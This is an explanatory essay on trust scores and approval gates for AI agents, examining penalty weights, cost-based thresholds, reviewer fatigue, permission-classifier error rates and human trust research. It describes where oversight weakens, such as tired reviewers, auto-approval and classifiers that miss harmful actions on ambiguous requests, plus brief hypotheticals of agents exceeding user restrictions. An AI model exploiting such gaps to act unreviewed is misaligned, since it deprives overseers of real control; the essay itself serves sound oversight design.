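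Double counting occurs in vendors' designs too. Nomotic, software that decides whether an agent's actions may proceed, gives each proposed action a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to Nomotic's *Weights and Vetoes*, the agent's trust can shift this score by up to 10% in either direction. Nomotic's *Trust Model* states that trust rises by 0.01 for each successful action and falls by 0.05 for each denial, on the grounds that one bad action can do disproportionate harm. An optional setting also calculates the thresholds from the costs of the two errors. With that setting on, the cost of a bad action affects both the action's score, through the agent's trust, and the threshold for that score. The documentation presents this as a "coupled system" but does not explain how to avoid counting the same harm twice.

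A weighted score is also easy to misread. In the long run, a score of 0.82 could belong to an agent with an approval rate of 82% if k is 1, 90% if k is 2, or 96% if k is 5. An owner who takes 0.82 to mean that 18% of drafts are bad could be wrong by a factor of four. More data will not correct the error, because the weighted score doesn't converge to the approval rate. Efferson and colleagues found the same in their model of biased beliefs, which could move in the right direction but never get arbitrarily close to the truth.

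That is awkward for Schachter, who wants non-technical users to understand every part of his system so they can judge how far to trust it. Showing the plain approval rate beside the score would help.

### Reasons to weight the score anyway

A program that stores two counts and compares their ratio with one cut-off is easy to build and explain. If the agent does one kind of task with similar stakes each time, the equivalence means that the owner loses little by putting the cost in the weight.

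Thresholds based on costs are also easy to get backwards. Nomotic's *Cost-Sensitive Governance* divides the cost of a false rejection by the combined cost of a false rejection and a false approval, then requires at least that much confidence before an action can proceed. For a trading agent whose false approvals cost ten times as much as its false rejections, this gives 0.09, which the software raises to its minimum of 0.15. A customer-service agent with equal costs gets a stricter threshold of 0.50. The 0.09 is actually the highest chance of a bad action that the trading agent should accept, so the required confidence that an action is acceptable should be 0.91. The documentation calls the result counterintuitive but still uses the formula, and another of its examples describes a threshold falling from 0.50 to 0.15 as "gradually tightening governance". The setting is off by default, so the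 rule may never have affected most users.

Someone told to count each rejection five times would find it hard to make that mistake. Still, raising a cut-off from 0.85 to 0.92 is no more complicated than doubling a penalty, so simplicity is a reason to avoid elaborate formulas but only a weak reason to prefer weights to thresholds.

A company with many agents might also want a single cut-off, so that 0.85 means "may act alone" everywhere. It could then put the differences between tasks into k. The equivalence shows that this works if each task has its own weight and its actions all have similar stakes. A cut-off of 0.85 already allows for an R of 5.7, so k should be R / 5.7. For contracts with an R of 50, k would be about 8.8. For lunches with an R of 2, it would be about 0.35, so a rejection should count for less than an approval. Schachter's weight of 2 is the same for every task, so it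 doesn't let one cut-off work for all of them.

The remaining reason for caution is that the owner may not know how reliable her reviews are or whether tomorrow's emails will resemble today's. A heavy penalty is a poor safeguard against a change in the work, because it has no effect on an agent with no rejections. After twelve approvals, that agent's score is 13/14, or 0.93, whether k is 1 or 100. A higher threshold would affect the agent, and so would starting counts that assume more rejections, such as (1, 3) instead of (1, 1).

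Another advantage of sceptical starting counts is that their effect fades as decisions accumulate. Suppose the owner approves 1,900 drafts and rejects 100, a rate of 95%. With starting counts of (1, 3) and equal weights, the score is 0.949, while with (1, 1) and a double penalty it is 0.904. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022) gives some support for starting sceptically. In its simulations of decision-makers gathering evidence, individuals and small groups evolved a starting point that leaned away from the costlier error. Large cooperative groups, which already avoided both kinds of error well, did not evolve this bias even when the costs were very unequal.

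The argument is stronger when it concerns the reviewer. The tired owner in the earlier example approved 97.5% of the agent's drafts although only 90% were acceptable, so counting her verdicts equally makes the score too high. Counting each rejection about 4.3 times would lower it to 0.90. The program cannot estimate the agent's reliability accurately without knowing how many bad drafts she missed. McKay and Efferson had this kind of constraint in mind, and under it, erring on the low side may be sensible.

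The weight is then needed because her approvals are weak evidence, and it would be needed even if the two errors were equally harmful. The right value of k also depends on the reviewer. For the attentive owner, who approved 88% of the same agent's drafts, k would have to be about 0.8. If an owner approved every draft, no value of k would change the score.

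## How much more does a rejection reveal than an approval?

Even if both errors were equally harmful, an owner could have reason to react more strongly to a rejection. When an agent nearly always gets its drafts approved, she expects the next approval and learns little from it. She learns more from a rejection because it surprises her.

Counting approvals and rejections equally already gives a rejection more effect on a high score. Suppose the email agent has Beta counts of (95, 5), for a score of 0.95. An approval would raise the score to 0.9505, while a rejection would lower it to 0.9406. The fall is 19 times as large as the rise, and the agent would need 19 approvals after the rejection to get back to 0.95. At any score s, a rejection moves the score s / (1 − s) times as far as an approval. That ratio is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 99 at a score of 0.99.

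This imbalance keeps the score accurate. If the owner approves 95% of drafts, 19 small rises balance each large fall and the score stays near 0.95. With Schachter's double weight, the fall is about 38 times the rise, and the score drifts down towards 0.90 although the agent has not changed. To justify the double weight, a defender would have to show that rejections are more informative than equal counting already assumes.

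### Evidence about one action

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a verdict. It is the probability of the verdict if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Say a reviewer rejects 40% of dangerous actions and 10% of acceptable ones. A rejection is then four times as probable for a dangerous action as for an acceptable one, so the owner should multiply her earlier odds that the action is dangerous by four. If the reviewer rejected both kinds equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the verdict would not change her odds.

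Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, which suited the company's case for replacing permission prompts.

The experiment did not measure how often testers rejected harmless commands. The calculation below, which is not Anthropic's, uses 3% instead, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject. This assumes that nearly all prompts are for harmless commands. A rejection is then about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one (13.6% / 3%). An approval is about 1.12 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one (97% / 86.4%).

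Likelihood ratios from independent verdicts multiply, so their logarithms add and are a convenient measure of evidence. The logarithm of 4.5 is about 13 times that of 1.12, so about 13 independent reviewers would have to approve a command to cancel one reviewer's rejection of it.

Even a rejected command is probably harmless. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, a rejection raises the chance of danger to 4.4%, and an approval lowers it to 0.9%.

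The 3% comes from people working on their own projects and the 13.6% from paid testers, so the comparison mixes two populations. The result is also sensitive to the figure used for the false-alarm rate. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate at 93%. If the remaining 7% is used as the false-alarm rate, a rejection would favour "dangerous" by only 1.9 to 1.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both rates in the same people. Their 80 volunteers each judged twelve actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt rejected 45.0% of the harmful actions and 8.3% of the acceptable ones. Harmful actions were therefore 5.4 times as likely to be rejected as acceptable ones, not far from the 4.5 above. But acceptable actions were 1.67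 times as likely to be approved as harmful ones, so a rejection carried only 3.3 times as much evidence as an approval, rather than 13.

The study was small, and people are probably more alert when half the requests they see are harmful than on an ordinary working day. Still, the study suggests that the figure of 13 is due in large part to how little attention Anthropic's testers were paying.

### Evidence about the agent

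A single verdict is much weaker evidence of how reliable the agent is, which is what a trust score is meant to estimate. Suppose 1% of a careful agent's actions are bad, and 10% of a careless agent's. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3% rejects 3.1% of the careful agent's proposals and 4.1% of the careless agent's, so a rejection is only 1.3 times as likely if the agent is careless. Even then, two in three rejections are false alarms.

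An approval favours "careful" by only 1.01 to 1. A rejection still provides about 27 times as much evidence, although neither provides much. If the agent is careless, it would take about 2,200 verdicts, on average, for the evidence to favour "careless" by 20 to 1.

With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, about 21 verdicts would be enough. But a rejection from that reviewer still provides 24 times as much evidence as an approval, nearly the same ratio as for the poor reviewer. The ratio is high for both mainly because rejections are rare, so it is almost no use for judging whether a reviewer is any good.

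When rejections and approvals count equally, a rejection already moves a score of 0.97 by 32 times as much as an approval does. Setting k to 24 or 27 would be a mistake because it would count the rarity of rejections twice. The argument from evidence works better for a score that rises and falls by fixed steps, such as Nomotic's, because that score has no built-in imbalance and its designer has to supply one.

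The owner also doesn't need to give rejections a heavier weight to allow for the bad drafts she misses, provided she knows her own error rates. The tired owner from the earlier example had a catch rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, and she rejected 2.5% of the agent's drafts. If every draft were good, she would reject 1.1% of them, and her actual rate is 1.4 points higher than that. If every draft were bad, her rate would be 13.9 points higher. Dividing 1.4 by 13.9 gives 10%, the true share of bad drafts.

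The correction is sensitive to the rates she assumes, though. If she believed her false-alarm rate was 2% instead of 1.1%, the same calculation would give 3.8% bad drafts. To learn her catch rate, she would also need planted test cases, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends for testing reviewers.

### How fatigue raises the ratio

Over a long session, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5%. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, a rejection favoured "dangerous" by 5.7 to 1 early in the session and by 1.7 to 1 late in it. An approval favoured "acceptable" by 1.17 to 1 early and by 1.02 to 1 late. Both verdicts lost most of their value as evidence, but approvals lost a larger share. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, a rejection carried 11 times as much evidence as an approval early in the session and 25 times as much late in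 it.

If the catch rate fell to 3%, the reviewer would be rejecting commands at random. The ratio would approach 32 as the evidence in both verdicts approached zero. An owner who raised the penalty to match the ratio would be giving more weight to rejections that had become nearly meaningless. It would make more sense to count both verdicts for less when they come late in a long session.

All this assumes that tired people raise as many false alarms as fresh ones. If the false-alarm rate had dropped to 1%, a late rejection would still favour "dangerous" by 5 to 1, and only approvals would be nearly useless as evidence. The experiment can't show whether the rate dropped.

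Something like fatigue also seems to occur over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews in which 400 repeat reviewers assessed code written by AI agents for public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

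The agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, partly because of the missing comments, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the reviewers were right to relax. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers do not seem to have grown lenient about everything, but this fits either explanation.

A trust score can't show whether the agents had got better or the reviewers had stopped looking either. A score that counts approvals and requests for changes equally, and ignores reviews with only comments, would have risen from 0.71 to 0.88. That is high enough to pass Schachter's cut-off for acting alone, whichever explanation is right.

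Some actions are approved without anyone looking at them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of its coding agent's users have at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. If the software logs these actions as approvals, the agent gains trust from actions that nobody reviewed.

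Fatigue also affects how much an owner should review. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, then catches a steadily smaller share, down to one in five.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
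|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing less lets some dangerous actions run unseen, but it leaves the reviewer more attentive to the rest. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed decline in attention, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real people. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike anyone in Anthropic's or Hossain's studies. Many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting because the guard, which decides what to pass on, is weak.

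### Better reviewers and automated ones

If fatigue makes approvals worthless before it does the same to rejections, a more attentive reviewer should restore the value of approvals first. Hossain and colleagues' results fit this. They designed an interface that shows the user's original restriction and what the pending action would do in combination with earlier steps. The 20 people who used it rejected 75.8% of harmful actions, up from 45.0% with the ordinary prompt, but they also rejected 14.2% of acceptable ones, up from 8.3%.

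Software can also act as the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, told to lean towards blocking, checks each action, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage changed these rates to the 0.4% and 17% mentioned earlier.

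In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to cancel old jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. They counted an action as harmful if it affected anything outside the user's instructions. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 harmful actions (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 acceptable ones (31.9%).

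The table compares these reviewers with Anthropic's testers. The last three columns are arithmetic on the published rates.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected | Acceptable actions rejected | A rejection favours "harmful" by | An approval favours "acceptable" by | Evidence in a rejection relative to an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (stand-in) | 4.5 | 1.12 | 13 |
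| Volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Volunteers, new interface | 75.8% | 14.2% | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Classifier, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 11 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Classifier, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 208 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests | 29.7% | 31.9% | 0.93 | 0.97 | neither is useful |

With the new interface, a rejection was no more informative than with the ordinary prompt, because people rejected more of everything. The gain was all in the approvals, which became about as informative as the rejections. (Part of that gain may be chance, since each group made only 240 decisions.)

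With the fast filter, an approval is slightly stronger evidence than a rejection. A reviewer who errs on the side of blocking raises many false alarms but misses little, so an action they approve is probably fine. Similarly, an owner who dismisses any draft she has doubts about would have more reason to raise her trust in the agent after an approval than to lower it after a rejection.

On Anthropic's figures, a block by the full classifier is very strong evidence of harm, at 208 to 1, though this number is rough because the catch rate rests on only 52 cases. In the ambiguous cases, a block was no evidence of harm. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as they could. Most of their labels came from another AI model, although a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44. The classifier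 has also changed since their test, and Anthropic says it has used later attacks to strengthen it.

The same reviewer's verdicts can be very informative on one kind of task and useless on another. A trust score that subtracted double for each block would penalize an agent for being given vague instructions, because on those tasks the agent would lose trust at about the same rate whether it respected the user's limits or ignored them.

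### Rejections that mean little

People also reject actions for reasons unrelated to harm. The email agent's owner may dismiss a good draft because she prefers a warmer tone or has decided to phone the client instead. Neither dismissal is a reason to doubt that the agent can send email safely, yet Schachter's rule adds 2 to beta each time.

Approval of a plan for a larger piece of work is especially likely to depend on taste. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans must be bad, but a user may also reject a sound plan because she wants a different approach or has just thought of another requirement. Under Schachter's rule, an agent with a 39% rejection rate would settle at a score of 0.44, well inside the Restricted tier. If approvals and rejections counted equally, the score would be 0.61.

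Suppose that one plan in ten is bad, and that users reject 80% of the bad plans and 35% of the good ones. They would then reject about 39% of plans overall, as Anthropic's users do. A bad plan would be 2.3 times as likely as a good one to be rejected, while a good plan would be 3.3 times as likely as a bad one to be approved. If the score moved in fixed steps, the evidence would justify a smaller step for a rejection than for an approval on plans like these.

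Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and rule-following reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71 on the equivalent measure for pairs), but the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

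If an agent proposed exactly these actions, the pragmatic reviewer would accept 70% of them as safe and the cautious one 36%, so the agent's score would depend mostly on who was reviewing. Simulated reviewers may disagree more or less than real ones do, and Turan's actions were unusually hard to judge.

Real people split in a similar way in a browser game. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an agent's commands. They rejected some harmless commands 43% to 59% of the time. Another command, which displays a settings file, split them 46 to 54. That command is risky only if the file contains passwords, and the prompt gave players no way to tell. The players were racing against a clock, and about a third of the commands were threats, so the rates would not carry over to ordinary work. But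 when a rejection depends on a fact about the user's computer that the agent could not have known, it is poor evidence that the agent is careless.

An owner could recover some of the lost information by recording why she rejected an action. A rejection marked "would have leaked the contract" can then count differently from one marked "I'll phone instead", which probably shouldn't affect the score.

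### Edited approvals

Approvals also differ from one another, and Schachter tries to use the difference by giving less credit for edited drafts. The full scale has five steps.

| Share of the draft changed | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|
| None | alpha + 1 |
| 1–15% | alpha + 0.7 |
| 16–40% | alpha + 0.3 |
| 41–70% | no change |
| More than 70% | beta + 0.5 |

A rewrite lowers the agent's score by less than the 2 deducted for a dismissal, on the reasoning that the owner still chose to send some version of the draft. Schachter calls this the most useful feature he added and reports that scores matched the agents' quality better afterwards, but he gives no figures.

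The scale ranks evidence sensibly, but smaller credits mainly slow an agent's progress through the tiers. Suppose the owner rewrites 30% of every draft and never dismisses one. Each approval adds 0.3 to alpha and nothing to beta, so the score keeps rising towards 1. Under his tier rules, this agent qualifies to send email without asking after 38 drafts, compared with 12 for an agent whose drafts need no changes. Only the separate check on each action's stakes might still stop it. The smaller credit has more effect once the owner dismisses something, because each dismissal offsets almost seven approvals instead of two.

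Splitting each verdict between the two counts would fix this. If the owner changed 30% of the text in every draft, and each draft added 0.3 to alpha and 0.7 to beta, the score would settle near 0.3 and the agent would never qualify. Minor edits would need to add more to alpha, such as 0.95, with 0.05 going to beta. Otherwise, an agent whose owner always adjusts the greeting could never act alone.

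Fatigue also makes the scale less accurate. A tired owner may approve a draft without reading it, and because she changed nothing, the agent gets full credit for the approval that gives the least evidence of good work. If she corrects one date and then approves, the agent gets only 0.7, even though the correction shows that she read the draft and found little wrong with it.

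## Do people lose trust faster than they gain it?

Schachter's other reason for counting a rejection twice was that human trust also builds slowly and erodes quickly. Studies of trust have found many sharp falls after bad news or a machine's failure. But even a score that counts successes and failures equally falls faster than it rises once it is high. To show that people give failures extra weight, an experiment has to find a larger fall than equal counting would produce.

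### News about a nuclear plant

Risk researchers use the term "asymmetry principle" for the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that disputes over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance, and that technological and social changes that destroy trust make these disputes worse.

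Bad news affected people's trust much more than good news did in a survey archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). The respondents, mostly University of Oregon students, considered 45 news events at a fictitious nuclear power plant. They judged each event as though it were the only thing they had heard, indicating whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and by how much.

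This is hard to turn into a penalty ratio because the good and bad events were not two outcomes of the same trial. A radiation leak is a disaster, while a well-run safety course is roughly what people expect of a nuclear plant, so the leak should matter more under almost any rule. With an email draft, the owner can approve or dismiss the same draft. The predictions of equal counting also depend on how much people trust the plant to begin with, and a fictitious plant has no record on which to base that trust.

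How much people already trusted an industry mattered a good deal. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry showed less trust after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it.

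If people counted successes and failures equally, the reverse should happen. Someone whose trust is at 0.2 would find a success more surprising than a failure, so a success should move her trust four times as far. The distrustful respondents seem instead to have given more weight to news that fitted what they already believed.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate these explanations in a survey of 396 people about genetically modified food in Britain. Negative events again affected trust more than positive ones. Most of this difference arose because people with clear opinions, for or against, interpreted events to suit their existing views, and British opinion leaned against such food.

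Among people with intermediate attitudes, however, negative events had the greater effect. This is the best evidence for the asymmetry principle in these surveys, because if people counted good and bad events equally, trust among those in the middle would rise and fall by about the same amount. It is not conclusive, since someone who is undecided about modified food may not have middling trust in its regulators, and the good and bad events were still not matched.

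### Watching a machine succeed and fail

Experiments with machines avoid the problem of matching events, because each trial either succeeds or fails. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarizes the classic experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and dropped sharply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40.

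Equal counting also predicts a sharp drop after a long run of successes. If the counts start at (1, 1) and the pump works 25 times, the score reaches 0.963. The last success raised it by 0.0014, and the first failure lowers it by 0.034, about 24 times as much. We need to know whether people's trust fell by much more than 3 or 4 points out of 100, and "sharply" is too vague to settle that.

Yang and colleagues ran their own experiment with more frequent failures. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then tried to recognize them in 40 trials. In each trial, they chose between two pictures and received a recommendation from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated the software. Failures changed trust more than successes did.

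Trust would fall more after a failure than it rises after a success in almost any pattern where trust levels off, as Yang's group reports an average person's trust does. Once someone's trust in software that is right 90% of the time has leveled off, each fall has to cancel nine rises on average. At 70% reliability, each fall has to cancel about 2.3 rises. Larger falls than rises are therefore weak evidence of a bias against failure.

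The experiment shows that people's trust depends on luck. When the software gave bad advice, trust fell further if participants ended up with the wrong answer than if they ignored the advice and answered correctly. Psychologists call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. Good advice also raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong.

Rejecting an action at an approval gate resembles the case where the participant ignores bad advice. The email agent proposes sending a contract to the wrong client, the owner dismisses the draft, and nothing bad happens. If Schachter wanted his rule to resemble human trust, he should arguably deduct less for a dismissed draft than for a sent email that did harm.

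### Fitting a weight to each person

The most direct test, Guo and Yang's (2020) *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, uses the same Beta counts as Schachter. It assumes that a person adds one weight to alpha whenever a robot succeeds and a different weight to beta whenever it fails. The penalty ratio, k, is the failure weight divided by the success weight. Guo and Yang estimated both weights and the starting counts separately for each person.

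The data came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. Even with equal weights, the model would produce larger falls than gains when trust is high, so the larger failure weight is evidence of an additional penalty for failures. The earlier experiments could not provide that evidence.

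Guo and Yang plot the weights but do not state a typical ratio. One of their diagrams uses 50 for failure and 20 for success, which would make k 2.5, but those numbers only illustrate the formula. The study therefore supports a k above 1 for most people, but it does not specifically support Schachter's value of 2.

Guo and Yang's model predicted trust fairly well. After ten trials of practice, and with a fresh trust report every ten trials, its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's and 0.139 for one called Optimo. The error fell to 0.059 with a report every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25th. But Guo and Yang did not test a version of their model with equal weights, so we can't tell from the low error whether the unequal weights made the predictions good.

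How people use a rating scale could also produce an apparent penalty. Suppose a participant correctly judges that the detector is right 80% of the time, but rates her trust at 0.70 because she takes "trust" to mean more than a success rate. In the long run, the model can match that rating only if k is about 1.7, even if she weighs successes and failures equally. Participants also rated how reliable they thought the drones were, so fitting the weights to those ratings would be a useful check.

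### A robot fetches some bricks

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured trust in a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. Thirty Virginia Tech students worked with it on two tasks inspired by construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other, it went to count the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed as the researchers had planned, then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The students filled in a 14-question trust scale at each stage.

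The table gives the average scores out of 100. The row for equal counting is arithmetic on those averages.

| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the failure, if trust followed equal counting | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

In the fetching task, the failure weighed only about 1.1 times as much as the success, although the students' trust rose by 11.2 points and fell by 19.5. The point changes therefore support the asymmetry principle less strongly than they appear to. Starting counts of about 1.37 successes and 0.73 failures give the initial score of 65.3, and one success raises it to 76.5, matching the students' trust. Adding one failure with the same weight lowers the score to 57.8, only slightly above the 57.0 to which the students' trust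 fell.

For the counting task, the same method gives a ratio of about 1.4. Both figures are rough because they come from group averages, and Naderi and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, so 65.2 was not everyone's level of trust just before counting began. The happy face may also have raised trust more than success alone would have. If so, these ratios understate the penalty for failure.

### Who loses trust quickly?

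In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of people whose trust changes in similar ways. Fifty-one participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could widen the robots' formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported changes in their trust during the search.

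The researchers used two kinds of number to describe each person's trust, one for how much of it carried over from moment to moment and one for how strongly it responded to the robots' performance. Both could differ between good and bad spells. The researchers sorted people by the carry-over numbers alone. For 59.2%, trust carried over about equally in good and bad spells. Another 32.6% mostly lost trust faster in bad spells than they gained it in good ones, and 8.2%, about four people, did the opposite.

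Most people seem to respond more strongly to bad performance than to good. In the largest group, the coefficient was 24.2 for bad performance and 8.88 for good, a ratio of 2.7. Williams and colleagues point out this asymmetry. Even in the group they call "optimistic", bad performance had the larger coefficient (202 against 114). In the "pessimistic" group, both coefficients were negative, which taken literally means that bad performance slightly raised trust, so the labels are only a rough guide.

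A ratio of 2.7 also doesn't show that people give failures more weight than successes. A score that weights them equally, when it stands at 0.73, also falls 2.7 times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. This model's response is the same at nearly every level of trust, so the ratio can't separate any effect of high trust from any bias against failure. When the researchers fitted one model to everybody at once, the ratio was only 1.2.

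Some people's trust hardly follows the machine's record. Guo and Yang found three types of people. Their model predicted the trust of "Bayesian decision makers" well. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust whatever the drones did. The label "Bayesian" is a little misleading, because the model allows extra weight on failures, so someone can fit it closely and still underestimate the machine.

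Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology beforehand, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted. Disbelievers were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking for themselves. Chung and Yang predicted a person's type from seven traits with 70% accuracy. However, they had measured 28 traits, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would differ between the types by chance alone, so some of the seven may not hold up.

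A fixed penalty of 2 can't match all these people. It may suit an owner who loses trust quickly, but an owner who never trusts the agent would find any rising score too high.

### False alarms and misses

All these models treat failures as alike, but a detector can either raise a false alarm when there is no threat or miss a real one. In research on alarms, compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, means taking no action when there is no warning. People have reason to comply less after a false alarm and to rely less after a miss.

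Chung and Yang's design shows how much an overall success rate can leave out. Their detector announced either "Danger" or "Clear" at each of 100 sites. The last two columns below are calculated from the numbers of correct and incorrect announcements.

| Overall reliability | Sites with a threat | False alarms | Misses | "Danger" was right | "Clear" was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 36 | 2 | 18% | 96% |
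| 70% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 75% |

The researchers gave the detector the same underlying ability to tell threats from harmless scenes in both cases. The results differ because threats were rarer in the first case. Someone using the 62% detector could reasonably ignore many of its warnings but would have more reason to believe its "Clear" messages than someone using the 70% detector, so a single trust rating can't cover both kinds of message.

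When an agent decides when to ask for approval, its request is similarly a kind of warning, and acting without asking is a kind of "Clear". If the email agent asks permission to confirm every lunch, its owner learns that most of its requests are unnecessary, but she learns nothing about the emails it sends without asking. If it sends the contract to the wrong client without asking, she learns that she can't rely on it to ask when it should. Schachter's rule raises the agent's trust score for each approved lunch, even though the request was a false alarm. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so many of those prompts may be false alarms in this sense.

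### What an apology repairs

After the apology, the students in Naderi's experiment regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. But every student saw the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have returned without it. They may have calmed down by the time they filled in the next questionnaire.

On the separate questions, the robot's score for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after it failed at fetching bricks. Overall ratings of its competence fell to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s after the apology. Ratings of its friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, above where they had started, so the students apparently liked the robot again before they thought it was competent.

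The recovery also varied between people, though the groups were tiny. Among the twelve students under 25, the restored trust faded after a short pause for reflection. The five people with the most favorable attitudes to robots lost only a little trust after a failure, and the apology made no difference to them. This fits the surveys about nuclear power and food, in which people's existing views shaped how they responded to the news.

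### Should the score copy its owner?

The evidence supports only a modest version of Schachter's claim. Most people probably give failures some extra weight, but much of the sharp fall in trust that people notice would happen even if they counted successes and failures equally. The only two ratios comparable to his figure of 2 come from the brick experiment, and they are about 1.1 and 1.4.

Even a firmly established ratio between how fast people lose trust and how fast they gain it wouldn't show that software should imitate them. Human trust also responds to luck, prior opinions and apologies. Nobody proposes adding 1 to alpha whenever an agent apologizes, which a chatbot can do without effort. A designer who leaves out those influences but keeps the heavier penalty needs a separate reason for it, such as the harm errors cause or the evidence a rejection provides.

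The owner's reactions also affect the score through her verdicts. If a near miss with a contract makes her dismiss drafts she would have approved the week before, the score falls even if dismissals carry no extra weight. Giving those dismissals double weight would count her loss of trust twice.

A better argument for imitation is that people may refuse to use a score that seems to drop too little after a mistake. An owner who has just stopped a contract from going to the wrong client may be alarmed to see the agent's score fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. But a button that lets her withdraw the agent's permission to send contracts would address her concern more directly, and the score could remain an honest estimate.

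The owner's trust may also depend on things other than how verdicts are weighted. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that labeling modified food, consulting the public, making companies liable for damage and providing a test to detect modified produce were particularly important for maintaining trust in regulation. These measures give people information, a say or someone to hold responsible. For the email agent, a readable log and a clear answer about who pays for a leak might help the owner's trust as much as any choice of k.

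Models of human trust are probably more useful for predicting how much an owner trusts an agent than for estimating how reliable the agent is. Guo and Yang suggest that a household robot could detect an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and try to win it back. That would be a mistake if the robot's performance justified the drop, so the software also needs a separate estimate of reliability. If an owner's predicted trust is 0.97 and test cases suggest that only 90% of the agent's drafts are acceptable, the software could show her some of the unacceptable ones.

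## How fast does each update rule build and destroy trust?

Schachter's rule and Nomotic's both subtract more for a rejection than they add for an approval, but a long clean record protects an agent much better under Schachter's. This difference depends partly on the penalty ratio and partly on whether the software keeps a running count of verdicts, moves the score by a fixed amount each time, or averages old results with new ones.

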